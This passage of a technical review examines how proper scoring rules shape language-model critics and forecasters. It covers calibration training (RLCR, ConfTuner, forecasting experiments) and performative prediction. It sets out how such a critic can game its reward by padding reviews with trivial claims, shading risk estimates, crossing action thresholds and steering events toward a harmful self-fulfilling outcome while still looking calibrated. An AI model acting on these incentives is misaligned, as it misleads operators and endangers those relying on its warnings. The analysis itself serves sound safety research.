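In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) get a similar separation without reinforcement learning. After the model has written an answer, they measure its probability of stating each whole percentage from 0 to 100. The loss is the average Brier loss over these percentages, weighted by the model's probability of stating each one. It is lowest when the model always states the percentage closest to the true probability. The average calibration error over five question sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model of similar size.

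### Which errors a reward tolerates

Every strictly proper rule gives the highest expected reward for stating the true probability, but the rules differ in how much they penalize a model for missing it. Tan and colleagues order rewards from those that penalize overconfidence more lightly to those that penalize underconfidence more lightly. The RLCR reward is in the middle because it penalizes errors of the same size equally in both directions. A reward at the underconfident end gives *r* for a right answer and *r* + ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 0.70, stating 0.90 lowers the expected reward by 0.130 under this rule, and stating 0.50 lowers it by 0.047.

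The trained models mostly followed this order, with rewards nearer the underconfident end producing less overconfidence. The exception was a model that often failed to follow the required output format. For a claim that data will be lost, overconfidence means overstating the risk, so an operator who fears missed warnings more than false alarms would choose a reward from the overconfident end. Passing the test for safe rewards did not guarantee good results. On the harder mathematics set, the most underconfident reward reduced accuracy on easy questions from 53% to 33%, though in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly.

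In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrive at the RLCR reward from a different starting point. They imagine a user who wants an answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). With a threshold of 0.80, a wrong answer scores −4, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

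They first stated the threshold in the prompt and trained on this reward. This failed because the model declined about equally often whatever the threshold was. They then had the model state a probability and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If every threshold counts equally, the average is exactly correctness minus the Brier loss, so RLCR suits a user whose threshold could be anywhere in that range. The head of infrastructure in the migration example would probably hold the work at a risk of 5% or 10%, and could give low thresholds more weight, which would produce a different proper rule.

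Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard problems. Its stated probabilities had a Brier loss of 0.161, compared with 0.518 for the same model trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was slightly higher (39.5% against 36.1%). The training algorithm also includes a second network that predicts the reward. The literature calls this network a critic too, although it writes no objections. Its predictions had a Brier loss of 0.141, which was better than that of the model's stated probabilities.

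On factual questions the order reversed, with 0.525 for the second network and 0.341 for the stated probabilities. Wu and colleagues say the model was as well calibrated on these questions as some much larger models, and conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The model learned to give somewhat higher probabilities to its right answers, but it answered only 5.8% of these questions correctly, so always stating 0 would have given a Brier loss of 0.058.

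They also trained models to put a probability on each step of a solution when only the final answer could be checked. One version multiplied the probabilities together. This let the model be overconfident about every step of a wrong solution, because ten steps at 80% still multiply to a reasonably low 11%. The other version used the lowest probability, which rewarded the model for identifying its weakest step. This version did better on individual steps, with a Brier loss of 0.251 compared with 0.305. An operator would face the same difficulty with a critic that lists ten ways the migration could lose data, if the operator learns only whether data was lost.

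### Five scoring rules on real events

The experiment closest to scoring risk claims is in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer yes-or-no questions about events 7 to 90 days ahead, such as whether a politician would win a particular election. The model saw only news published before a cutoff date. The researchers used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software produced the questions.

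The researchers trained five versions of the model, each with a different strictly proper rule as its only reward. Two of the rules were the logarithmic and Brier scores. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability given to what happened by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²). The other two were from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

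| Training reward | Brier loss | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.559 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.513 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.519 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.527 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.522 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.554 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always predicting 28.5% would give a Brier loss of 0.204. Training with each of the five rewards improved on the original model, and Beta(8,8) gave the smallest improvement.

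Turtel and colleagues report in their abstract that the model trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier loss, but it beat the logarithmic version by only 0.0005 in a single training run. When they repeated both conditions three times with different random seeds, the average Brier loss was lower for the logarithmic reward (0.1651) than for the Brier reward (0.1662). The logarithmic reward also had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066. These results give an operator little reason to prefer the Brier score just because Brier loss will later be used to judge the critic.

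The models trained on the Brier score and those trained on the logarithmic score differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. The researchers used a statistical model to separate bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), information (how well forecasts respond to relevant evidence) and noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome). Across the three repetitions, the Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less noise. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low noise matters most when someone acts on a single forecast, as an operator with one critic and one migration does, because averaging several forecasts can remove much of the noise. However, the study covers only one model and one set of questions, and the separation depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

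The training algorithm can distort the incentives that a proper scoring rule creates. Most of these experiments use some form of GRPO, which samples several outputs for a question and compares each score with the group's average. The original version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Turtel and colleagues omit this step because it changes the scale of the reward from one group to the next, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* omits it too.

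Dividing by the spread could drive a forecast far from the true risk. Suppose the true risk is 0.30 and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 0.30. When the event happens, the Brier score pushes the forecast up with a strength of 1.4, the slope of the score at that point. When it doesn't happen, the score pushes the forecast down with a strength of 0.6. Without the division, the pushes cancel on average, since 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.7 × 0.6, and the forecast stays at 0.30. Dividing by the spread makes the two pushes equally strong, but the downward push comes 70% of the time, so the forecast drifts towards 0, as it would under absolute error.

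### A critic that chooses its own claims

None of these papers trains a critic of plans or discusses what the *p*² result implies for one. Suppose the operator uses the RLCR reward, counts a claim as right if the event happens, and lets the critic make one claim about the migration. The critic gives a 0.9 probability that the work will overrun its maintenance window and a 0.05 probability that the migration will destroy the only copy of the customer records. If the critic reports these probabilities honestly, it earns an average reward of 0.81 for predicting the overrun and 0.0025 for predicting the loss of the records, so it does best to report the overrun.

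This preference for likelier claims is useful in question answering, where the developer wants the most likely answer. But when a critic reviews a plan, the most likely problem may be one the operator already expects, and the critic could score even higher by padding its review with trivial claims that are nearly certain to come true. Another formula of the same kind wouldn't help, because Tan and colleagues count a reward as safe only if the expected reward for an honest answer rises with its chance of being right. Every strictly safe reward in their sense therefore gives a higher expected reward to the likelier claim.

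Even when claims are weighted by severity, the critic can report the one with less expected harm, because the reward squares the probability. Suppose losing the records has a probability of 0.05 and would be 100 times as harmful as an overrun, which has a probability of 0.9. The expected harm is then 5 for the records and 0.9 for the overrun, but the weighted rewards are 0.25 and 0.81, so the critic still reports the overrun.

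The operator could correct this by giving the Brier loss a smaller weight. With a weight of 0.1, an honest claim earns *p* − 0.1*p*(1 − *p*), which is close to *p*. After weighting for severity, the claim about the records earns about 4.5 and the claim about the overrun about 0.9, so the critic reports the more serious risk. However, the critic has less incentive to state accurate numbers, because the penalty for any given error is a tenth as large.

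An operator who gives the critic a fixed list of questions doesn't need the correctness bonus. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting models could not choose which events to predict, so a proper score alone was enough.

### Whether the stated probability could affect the outcome

In all of these training experiments, the stated probability could not change the outcome it predicted. The confidence experiments compared answers with known correct ones. *Beyond Binary Rewards* used another language model to compare the answers in some of its tests, but that model did not see the stated probability. In the forecasting experiment, the events were already over by the time of training, and the system that looked up the outcomes did not see the forecasts.

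One possible exception occurred in an evaluation rather than in training. Wu and colleagues tested probabilities for individual steps by having GPT-5 judge whether each step was correct. The solutions GPT-5 read included the stated probabilities and the reasons for them, which may have influenced its verdicts.

The models could still affect the outcome by choosing what to answer. Each confidence-trained model predicted whether its own answer was right, and under the badly weighted rewards, an answer that was sure to be wrong earned more than one that might be right. Training then produced answers that were sure to be wrong, with almost perfectly accurate probabilities. A critic doesn't carry out the migration, so it can't make its predictions come true directly, but it can still affect the outcome because the operator reads its prediction before deciding what to do.

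## Why proper scoring fails when a warning changes the risk

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A critic's warning does this when the operator responds by adding a backup. Policymakers had long known about the problem, but standard machine learning theory assumed that predictions don't affect the data. Developers who saw the data shift after releasing a model usually just retrained it.

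Sometimes people make a prediction in order to stop it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition early enough to prevent it. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that accuracy can become "a paradoxical notion" when people act on predictions and their actions determine the outcome. Chan (2022) showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can then reward an expert for manipulating events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this happens under every strictly proper rule.

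### The response function

Let *r* again be the probability the critic states. The critic is predicting data loss within 30 days, whether or not the operator changes the plan. The response function *f* gives the true probability of data loss, *f*(*r*), once the critic has stated *r* and the operator has acted on it. When the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, as in weather forecasting, *f* is constant. Oesterheld and colleagues define *f*(*r*) as the probability the forecaster assigns to the outcome after stating *r*, and assume that the forecaster knows *f* and the operator does not. For a well-informed critic, the two definitions agree.

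If *f* falls as *r* rises, warnings are self-defeating. A higher stated risk prompts more precautions, which reduce the risk. Traffic forecasts work this way too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, point out that drivers fill a road after a service predicts it will be quiet. If *f* rises with *r*, warnings are self-fulfilling. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may cause one by prompting its readers to withdraw their money. A warning about a migration could also be self-fulfilling if it drove the company's best engineers away from the project.

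A critic whose warning changes the risk cannot simply state the risk it believes in, because that belief depends on the number it states. Suppose the risk of data loss is 40% without precautions, and the operator takes more precautions when the stated risk is higher. If the critic states 40%, the precautions reduce the risk to 26%. If it states 26% instead, the operator takes fewer precautions and the risk is 31%, so the corrected number is also wrong.

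The exception is a prediction of 29.4%, which leads the operator to take just enough precautions to make the risk 29.4%. This is a fixed point, a prediction *p* for which *f*(*p*) = *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the honest predictions because the critic still believes a fixed point after stating it.

### When an accurate prediction exists

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would react to them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two replies from 1954, a paper on prices by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and a paper on elections by Herbert Simon. Simon considered polls that draw voters towards the predicted winner or the underdog. All three argued that a public prediction can take the reaction into account and still come true, provided that the outcome responds continuously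 to the prediction.

For a yes-or-no event, both *r* and *f*(*r*) lie between 0 and 1, so *f*(*r*) is at least *r* when *r* = 0 and at most *r* when *r* = 1. If the graph of *f* has no jumps, it must therefore meet the diagonal line *f*(*r*) = *r* somewhere, and any point where it does is a fixed point. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this result to events with more than two outcomes.

The function *f* may have several fixed points. It has exactly one if it is continuous and always changes by less than the prediction does, which for a smooth curve means a slope between −1 and 1 with some margin. Two fixed points 0.2 apart would require *f* to change by 0.2 between them, but such a function changes by less. This is a case of Banach's fixed point theorem. When warnings are self-defeating, *f* falls as the prediction rises. If it is also continuous, it has exactly one fixed point, however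 steep it is, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once.

Real operators often act on thresholds, which makes *f* jump. Suppose the company takes a full backup if the stated risk is 10% or more, and that the backup cuts the risk from 30% to 2%. The actual risk is then 30% if the critic states less than 10% and 2% otherwise, so no statement is accurate. Under the Brier score, the critic does best by stating exactly 10%, the lowest figure that triggers the backup. Asking for a separate claim about each decision would remove the contradiction but create a different incentive problem.

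Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted scores fall on one side of a cutoff. He proves that a forecaster can stay calibrated even when *f* jumps, and without knowing *f*, if it can choose its predictions at random. Its calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes it has seen. In the backup example, the critic could state 9.9% for two migrations in seven, chosen at random, and 10% for the rest. About 10% of migrations would then lose data, so a check that treats 9.9% and 10% as nearly the same would find nothing wrong. But chance would decide which migrations got a backup.

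### What the Brier score rewards at a fixed point

When the critic influences the risk, both the squared error and the unpredictability in its expected Brier loss depend on what it states:

expected loss = (*r* − *f*(*r*))² + *f*(*r*)(1 − *f*(*r*))

Write *f*′ for the slope of *f*. As *r* increases, the expected loss changes at the rate

2(*r* − *f*(*r*))(1 − *f*′(*r*)) + *f*′(*r*)(1 − 2*f*(*r*))

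At a fixed point *p*, the stated and true risks are equal, so the first term is zero and the rate is

*f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*)

At any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, this has to be zero for an honest report to be the best one. Otherwise the critic can lower its expected loss by moving its report slightly in one direction. It is zero only if *f*′(*p*) = 0, so that small changes in the warning don't affect the risk, or if *p* is one half. Fixed points at 0 and 1 are exempt because the loss there is zero.

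The critic gains because the penalty for a small misstatement is very small. An error of one percentage point has a squared error of only 0.0001, and halving the error divides that penalty by four. The change in unpredictability is roughly proportional to the misstatement, so it outweighs the penalty when the misstatement is small.

The sign of the rate gives the direction in which the critic will depart from the fixed point.

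| | Fixed point below one half | Fixed point above one half |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defeating warning (*f* falls) | States more than the fixed point | States less |
| Self-fulfilling warning (*f* rises) | States less | States more |

In all four cases the critic pushes the true risk towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer. A self-defeating warning about an unlikely loss makes the loss even less likely, so the critic exaggerates the danger. If the loss is likely and precautions would reduce the risk, the critic plays down the danger and the operator takes fewer precautions.

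Even when the fixed point is at one half, the critic can have an incentive to report dishonestly. The fixed point has a lower expected loss than nearby reports if the slope of *f* there is below one half, but a higher expected loss if the slope is above one half. In the second case, the critic gains by moving its report in either direction.

### An example with precautions

The following response function is an illustration and does not come from the literature. Let *q* be the risk of data loss if the operator takes no precautions, and let precautions grow in proportion to the stated risk:

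*f*(*r*) = *q*(1 − *mr*)

Here *m* is the share of the risk that the operator would remove after a warning of 100%. The fixed point is *q*/(1 + *qm*). Setting the derivative of the expected Brier loss to zero gives the critic's best report, *q*(2 + *m*)/(2 + 4*qm*).

When *q* = 0.4 and *m* = 0.9, the values behind the 40% example above, the fixed point is 0.294, but the critic's best report is 0.337.

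| Stated risk | True risk afterwards | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.328 | 0.0164 | 0.2204 | 0.2368 |
| 0.294 | 0.294 | 0 | 0.2076 | 0.2076 |
| 0.337 | 0.279 | 0.0034 | 0.2010 | 0.2044 |
| 0.400 | 0.256 | 0.0207 | 0.1905 | 0.2112 |

The critic states a risk of 33.7% when the true risk, after the operator has reacted, is 27.9%, an overstatement of about six percentage points. Overstating the fixed point by one point would add about 0.0002 to the squared error and take 0.0015 off the unpredictability, so the critic raises its forecast until any further increase would add as much to the first as it takes off the second. The operator would struggle to notice the overstatement from the record, because it would take more than 200 similar migrations for the gap to reach two standard errors.

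This misstatement makes data loss a little less likely, but the operator also pays for precautions that an honest warning would not have prompted. For a dangerous plan where precautions help less, with *q* = 0.9 and *m* = 0.5, the fixed point is 0.621. The critic's best-scoring report is 0.592, and the true risk is then 0.634. The critic has understated the danger, and the company is more likely to lose data than if the critic had been honest. In both examples, the Brier score rewards the critic for making the outcome predictable, whether or not that makes the database safer.

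### Adjustments that stop being harmless

Scoring against a baseline *b* adds (*b* − *y*)² to the Brier score, where *y* is the outcome, and the RLCR reward adds *y*. Both rules are proper only if the critic cannot affect the added amount. That amount depends on *y*, so a critic whose warnings change the risk can affect it.

With a baseline of 0.05, the added amount is 0.9025 if data go missing and 0.0025 if they do not, so the critic gets an extra 0.90 when data go missing. In the precaution example with *q* = 0.4, its best report under this rule is 0.243, which makes the true risk 0.313. The critic would have exaggerated the risk under the plain Brier score, but with the baseline it understates the risk. The operator then takes fewer precautions, and the critic gets the larger amount more often. The RLCR reward is the same formula with a baseline of zero, for which the best report is 0.233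 and the true risk is 0.316.

In response, an operator might deduct one point from the Brier score whenever the migration loses data, to give the critic an incentive to prevent it. The critic then scores best by stating a risk of 0.442, and the true risk falls to 0.241. Data loss is rarer, but the stated risk is now almost twice the true one. All these rules are strictly proper in the ordinary sense, yet under them the critic gives the operator three quite different numbers for the same plan.

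### Every strictly proper rule has the same problem

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem in every situation. For any such rule and any probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function whose only fixed point is *p*, but under which some other report has a higher expected score than *p* (Proposition 1). The response function can have a slope below 1, so the problem can occur even when the world does not amplify predictions.

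The proof starts from an extreme case in which every prediction comes true, so that *f*(*r*) = *r*. Every report is then honest, and its expected score is *G*(*r*), the score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is *r*. For a strictly proper rule the graph of *G* curves upward, so it can't have its highest point at *p*, and some other report *r*′ has a higher score. Next, pull every outcome slightly towards *p* by setting

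*f*(*r*) = (1 − *α*)*r* + *αp*

For any *α* above 0, *p* is the only fixed point. But the expected score from stating *r*′ changes continuously with *α*, so if *α* is small enough, stating *r*′ still has a better expected score than stating *p*.

With the Brier score, *p* = 0.30 and *α* = 0.1, the critic minimizes its expected loss by stating 0. The true risk is then 0.03, and so is the expected loss. Stating 0.30, the only accurate probability, gives an expected loss of 0.21.

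When the critic has no influence, only strictly proper rules always make honesty the single best choice. Proposition 1 therefore implies that no rule can do this both with and without influence. It leaves open whether the cases where honesty is not the single best choice are rare. By Theorem 2, under some conditions, almost all cases are of this kind.

The argument for Theorem 2 generalises the calculation for the Brier score. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score of a report *r* is *G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*f*(*r*) − *r*), where *G*′ is the slope of *G*. At a fixed point *p* this changes at the rate

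*f*′(*p*)*G*′(*p*)

If the best report is a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, either *G*′ or the slope of the response function must be zero there. Because *G* curves upward, *G*′ is zero at no more than one probability, which is one half for both the Brier and the logarithmic scores. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a smooth response function drawn at random from a distribution that does not favour any exact value or slope. The chance that this function has a fixed point at exactly one half, or a slope of exactly zero at a fixed point, is zero. The best report is therefore almost never a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

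The theorem does not show how large the misstatement is, and a critic that was wrong by a thousandth of a percentage point would satisfy it. Its conditions also exclude an operator whose response changes only at certain thresholds of stated risk. Between two thresholds, the operator does the same thing whatever the stated risk, so *f* is flat and a critic at a fixed point there gains nothing from a small misstatement.

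If the operator acts only when the stated risk reaches a threshold, a critic has no incentive to shade its forecast slightly without reaching it, but may lower its expected loss by overstating the risk enough to reach the threshold. Suppose the operator takes precautions when the stated risk is at least 20%, and these cut the risk from 15% to 5%. A critic that honestly states 15% has an expected Brier loss of 0.1275. If it states 20%, the operator takes the precautions, the true risk falls to 5%, and the expected loss is 0.07.

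### Choosing which prediction comes true

When warnings are self-fulfilling there can be several fixed points, and a scoring rule then also gives the critic a preference among them. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that a newspaper uses to predict whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the prediction, and the probability of a run becomes

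*f*(*r*) = *r* − 1.5(*r* − 0.1)(*r* − 0.6)(*r* − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, the chance of a run is 10%, and if it prints 90%, the chance is 90%. The newspaper can honestly print either number, but the bank is much worse off if it prints 90%.

An honest system's expected score at each fixed point is *G*(*p*). Since *G* curves upward, a fixed point between two others never has the highest score. Under the Brier score, the expected loss is 0.24 at the middle fixed point and 0.09 at each of the outer two. A system that had to report a fixed point would therefore avoid 0.6 and have no preference between the outer two, whether its choice made a run probable or improbable.

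If the system can report any probability, the tie disappears. Near the lower fixed point, its best report is about 0.03, which leads to an 8% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.078. Near the upper one, its best report is 1, which leads to a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected loss of 0.054. The Brier score therefore rewards the system for causing the run, only because this response function makes a run easier to predict than no run. Under the logarithmic score, the best report is never 1 here, but the result is much the same, with a best report of about 0.97 and a 94% chance of a run.

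A calibration check cannot show that the newspaper has ended up at the wrong fixed point. If it prints 90% about many similar banks and nine in ten have a run, its record looks excellent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers because each prediction produces data that agree with it. The literature calls these predictions performatively stable, meaning that no other prediction would have scored better on the outcomes that followed. A performatively optimal prediction has the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome is included. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper rule, the performatively stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

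### Whether a fixed point is the right standard

Oesterheld and colleagues defend fixed points because a reader could conclude nothing useful from a stated probability if the true one could be far above or below it. They accept that accuracy is not enough. They write that a very capable system would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, and that failing this, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones. If a system reliably reported fixed points, people could limit its use to cases with a single fixed point whose consequences are acceptable.

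The operator of a migration needs to know whether precautions would reduce the risk, and a fixed point does not show this. In the precaution example, the fixed point of 0.294 describes the plan together with the operator's reaction to the warning. A plan with a 40% risk that precautions could largely remove has this fixed point, and so does a plan with a 29.4% risk that no precaution would change. The operator should spend money on precautions only for the first plan, but an honest critic reports 0.294 for both. The problem is that the critic was asked for a single probability that covers whatever the operator decides. A fixed point is still the only answer to that question that turns out to be accurate.

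Perdomo objects to judging predictions only by whether they match outcomes. In his example, a response function sets the event's probability by adding 0.01 to predictions of one half or less and subtracting 0.01 from higher ones. No single prediction is accurate, but a forecaster that chooses at random between one half and a number just above it can be calibrated to within any chosen margin. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst possible here. Always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, would have given an expected squared error of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that earlier writers set the wrong goal and that a good predictor must also steer events.

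The example shows that calibrated predictions can be useless, like those of the critic that gave every migration the same 10%, but not that the operator should prefer the prediction with the lowest squared error. Stating 0 makes the event happen 1% of the time, and stating 1 makes it happen 99% of the time. These two predictions have the same expected squared error, but if the event is the loss of the customer database, stating 0 is far better for the operator.

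Developers can build a preference about outcomes into the loss function, and *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* notes that work on performative prediction already uses losses this way. The critic would then choose its numbers to bring about a result, as it did when the operator deducted a point for data loss and it stated 44% for a risk of 24%. An operator who is willing to let the critic influence the outcome this way can accept such numbers, but one who wants to weigh the risk against the cost of a backup needs a probability that is still accurate after the operator acts on it.

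## How large the error is and whether a different scoring rule removes it

A critic's best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, but it might be close enough to one to be useful. In the migration example with gradual precautions, the critic overstated the risk by about six percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues derive upper limits on this error that depend on the scoring rule, so an operator could look for a rule that keeps those limits small.

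### Slope and curvature

As before, *G*(*p*) is the score that an honest critic expects when the true probability is *p*. If a critic states *r* and the true probability is *q*, its expected score is

*G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*q* − *r*)

The expected score is the height at *q* of the tangent to the curve *G* at *r*. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so a critic that cannot influence the outcome does best by stating *r* = *q*. Gneiting and Raftery's theorem also covers events with more than two outcomes, with one slope for each outcome.

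Once the critic has influence, both the slope and the curvature of the curve matter. The slope *G*′ measures how much the critic gains when the event becomes more likely, and the curvature *G*″ measures how quickly the penalty grows as a misstatement gets larger. For the Brier score, the slope is 2*p* − 1 and the curvature is 2 everywhere. At a stated risk of 30%, the slope is −0.4, so the critic gains 0.004 for each percentage point by which data loss becomes less likely.

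### The bounds

Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues applies to response functions *f* without jumps or corners at the critic's report. For a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring report *r* satisfies

|*r* − *f*(*r*)| ≤ |*f*′(*r*)| × |*G*′(*r*)| / *G*″(*r*)

To see why, suppose the critic moves its report slightly towards the true probability. The report becomes more accurate, which raises the expected score at the rate *G*″(*r*) × |*r* − *f*(*r*)|. The move also changes the true probability, which lowers the expected score at a rate of at most |*f*′(*r*)| × |*G*′(*r*)|. If the report already had the highest expected score, the gain can't be larger than the loss, and dividing by *G*″(*r*) gives the bound.

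For the Brier score, the right-hand side is |*f*′(*r*)| × |*r* − ½|. If |*f*′| never exceeds *L*, the error is at most *L*/2. If *L* is also below 1, the report lies within *L*|*r* − ½|/(1 − *L*) of the fixed point (Theorem 4).

In the migration example, *f* had a slope of −0.36 and the critic stated a risk of 0.337. The bound on the error is 0.36 × 0.163 = 0.059, which equals the actual error. The bound on the distance from the stated risk to the fixed point is looser, at 0.092 compared with an actual distance of 0.043. When warnings are self-defeating, the fixed point always lies between the stated risk and the true risk, so the stated risk is closer to the fixed point than to the true risk.

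An operator who knows a limit on the critic's influence can apply the bound to each report. If *L* is 0.1 and the critic states 30%, the true risk is between 28% and 32%.

The upper limit on the error is smaller under the logarithmic score. Oesterheld and colleagues calculate a limit equivalent to a gap in probability of 0.224*L*, compared with 0.5*L* for the Brier score. This makes little difference in the migration example, where the critic would state 33.5% under the logarithmic score when the true risk is 28.0%. The difference is larger for unlikely events. At a stated risk of 5%, the limit is 0.14*L* under the logarithmic score and 0.45*L* under the Brier score. However, the logarithmic score still leaves large errors in the odds when the fixed point is close to 0 or 1. The Brier score can do worse there, because the report that scores best is often exactly 0 or 1 when the true probability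 is neither.

### Simulated errors

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the Brier score with straight-line response functions whose slopes ranged from 0 to 1. The error with the least favourable fixed point reached the bound for every slope up to 0.5, and was 25 percentage points at a slope of 0.5. The error shrank for steeper slopes, because almost any prediction then comes nearly true.

A report can have a small error and still be far from the fixed point. If the slope is 0.9 and the fixed point is 45%, the critic's best report is 0, which makes the true risk 4.5%. Proposition 3 in the paper generalises this to every strictly proper rule. As the permitted slope approaches 1, some response functions have their only fixed point close to one end of the scale and their best report close to the other.

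These simulations use only positive slopes, which describe self-fulfilling predictions. They leave out the usual case for a critic, in which a warning prompts precautions. The same formulas give smaller errors in that case. With a fixed point of 29.4% and a slope of +0.36, the critic would state 2.9% when the true risk is 19.9%, an error of 17 points. With a slope of −0.36, the error is 6 points. The error is larger for a self-fulfilling prediction because the true risk moves in the same direction as the stated risk, which reduces the scoring penalty for misstating it. When a prediction is self-defeating, the two move in opposite directions and the penalty increases. If the true risk falls linearly as the stated risk rises, the error under the Brier score never exceeds about 6.7 points, whatever the slope.

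The second set of simulations had five possible outcomes, as a critic might face if it had to divide its probability among five levels of data loss. The researchers generated 1,000 random linear response functions and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. They measured Euclidean distance by squaring the gap in probability for each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. For a yes-or-no event, this is √2 times the gap in probability.

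Across the remaining 948 cases, the mean inaccuracy, measured as the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities, was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. A quarter of the inaccuracies were below 0.042 and a quarter were above 0.138. The mean distance between the best-scoring report and the fixed point was 0.152, or about 11 points. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities (0.41) than with the strength of the influence (0.31).

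These averages come from random response functions rather than observed operator behavior, so they can't predict the error of a real critic. They do show that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

### Exponential scoring rules

The bound in Theorem 3 is small if the slope of *G* is small compared with its curvature at every probability. For the exponential curve *G*(*r*) = e^(*Kr*), the slope divided by the curvature is 1/*K* everywhere, so the error is at most *L*/*K*. The operator can make the error on a yes-or-no claim as small as it likes by choosing a large enough *K* (Theorem 5). If *L* is below 1, it can also bring the report as close as it likes to the fixed point.

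The drawback is that the rule barely penalizes errors at some probabilities. The penalty for a small misstatement is proportional to the curvature, which is e^(*K*/6) times as large at a probability of 2/3 as at 1/2. For a slope of 0.36, Oesterheld and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of about 70 with a tolerance of 0.01 and about 4,800 with a tolerance of 0.005. These ratios are too low for the stated tolerances because a mistake in their proof selects a rule that allows twice the stated tolerance. Keeping the Euclidean distance within 0.01, or about 0.7 percentage points, therefore requires the ratio of 4,800 and a *K* of about 51.

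A model trained on such a score might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. A human expert would have to accept millions of dollars for one forecast and a few cents for another. Theorem 6 shows that any proper rule with a similar guarantee must have very uneven stakes once the tolerance is small enough, even between probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The minimum ratio between stakes grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. For a slope of 0.36 and a tolerance of 0.001, it is nearly 500,000. For a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives a number below 1, so the theorem does not rule out a milder rule.

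As written, the exponential rule also favours high risks, because it gives an honest critic its highest expected score when data loss is certain. The operator can reverse this preference by using e^(*K*(1 − *r*)). If a response function has several fixed points, the critic will then report something close to the lowest one. The reversed rule still penalises errors very unevenly. With *K* at 51, a small misstatement about a 5% risk lowers the expected score over 300,000 times as much as the same misstatement about a 30% risk, so a few routine migrations would dominate the critic's training.

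Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) suggest another way to shrink a similar bound, which is to add a regularisation term to the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this for forecasting because the resulting rule is improper even when the critic has no influence on the outcome.

### Three or more outcomes

Suppose the claim has three possible outcomes: no data loss, temporary loss and permanent loss. By Theorem 7, no proper scoring rule can then make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on its slope.

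With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and *G* can be pictured as a surface above it. With only two outcomes, the critic can only move its forecast towards the event or away from it. On the triangle, it can also move along a contour line, where the height of the surface stays the same. For any proper rule, the proof uses a nearly straight piece of contour to construct a response function in which a misstatement along the contour moves the true probabilities uphill. The critic's expected score is then higher for this misstatement than for any nearly accurate report. A steeper surface doesn't help, because the gain from moving the true probabilities uphill grows with the steepness as fast as the penalty for the misstatement does.

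The theorem still applies if the forecast is split into three yes-or-no claims, each with its own exponential rule, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the three-way forecast.

When the slope is small, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the slope, far below what the Brier score allows, so a rule for three outcomes could still be much better than the Brier score. The paper does not construct one.

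### Flat pay and audits

Chan starts from a true risk *p* that exists before the critic makes a forecast. In the drift model, the forecast pulls the risk part of the way towards itself:

*f*(*r*) = *dr* + (1 − *d*)*p*

Here *d* is the drift, between 0 and 1. Under the Brier score, with *d* below one half, the best report is

*p* − *d*(1 − 2*p*)/(2 − 4*d*)

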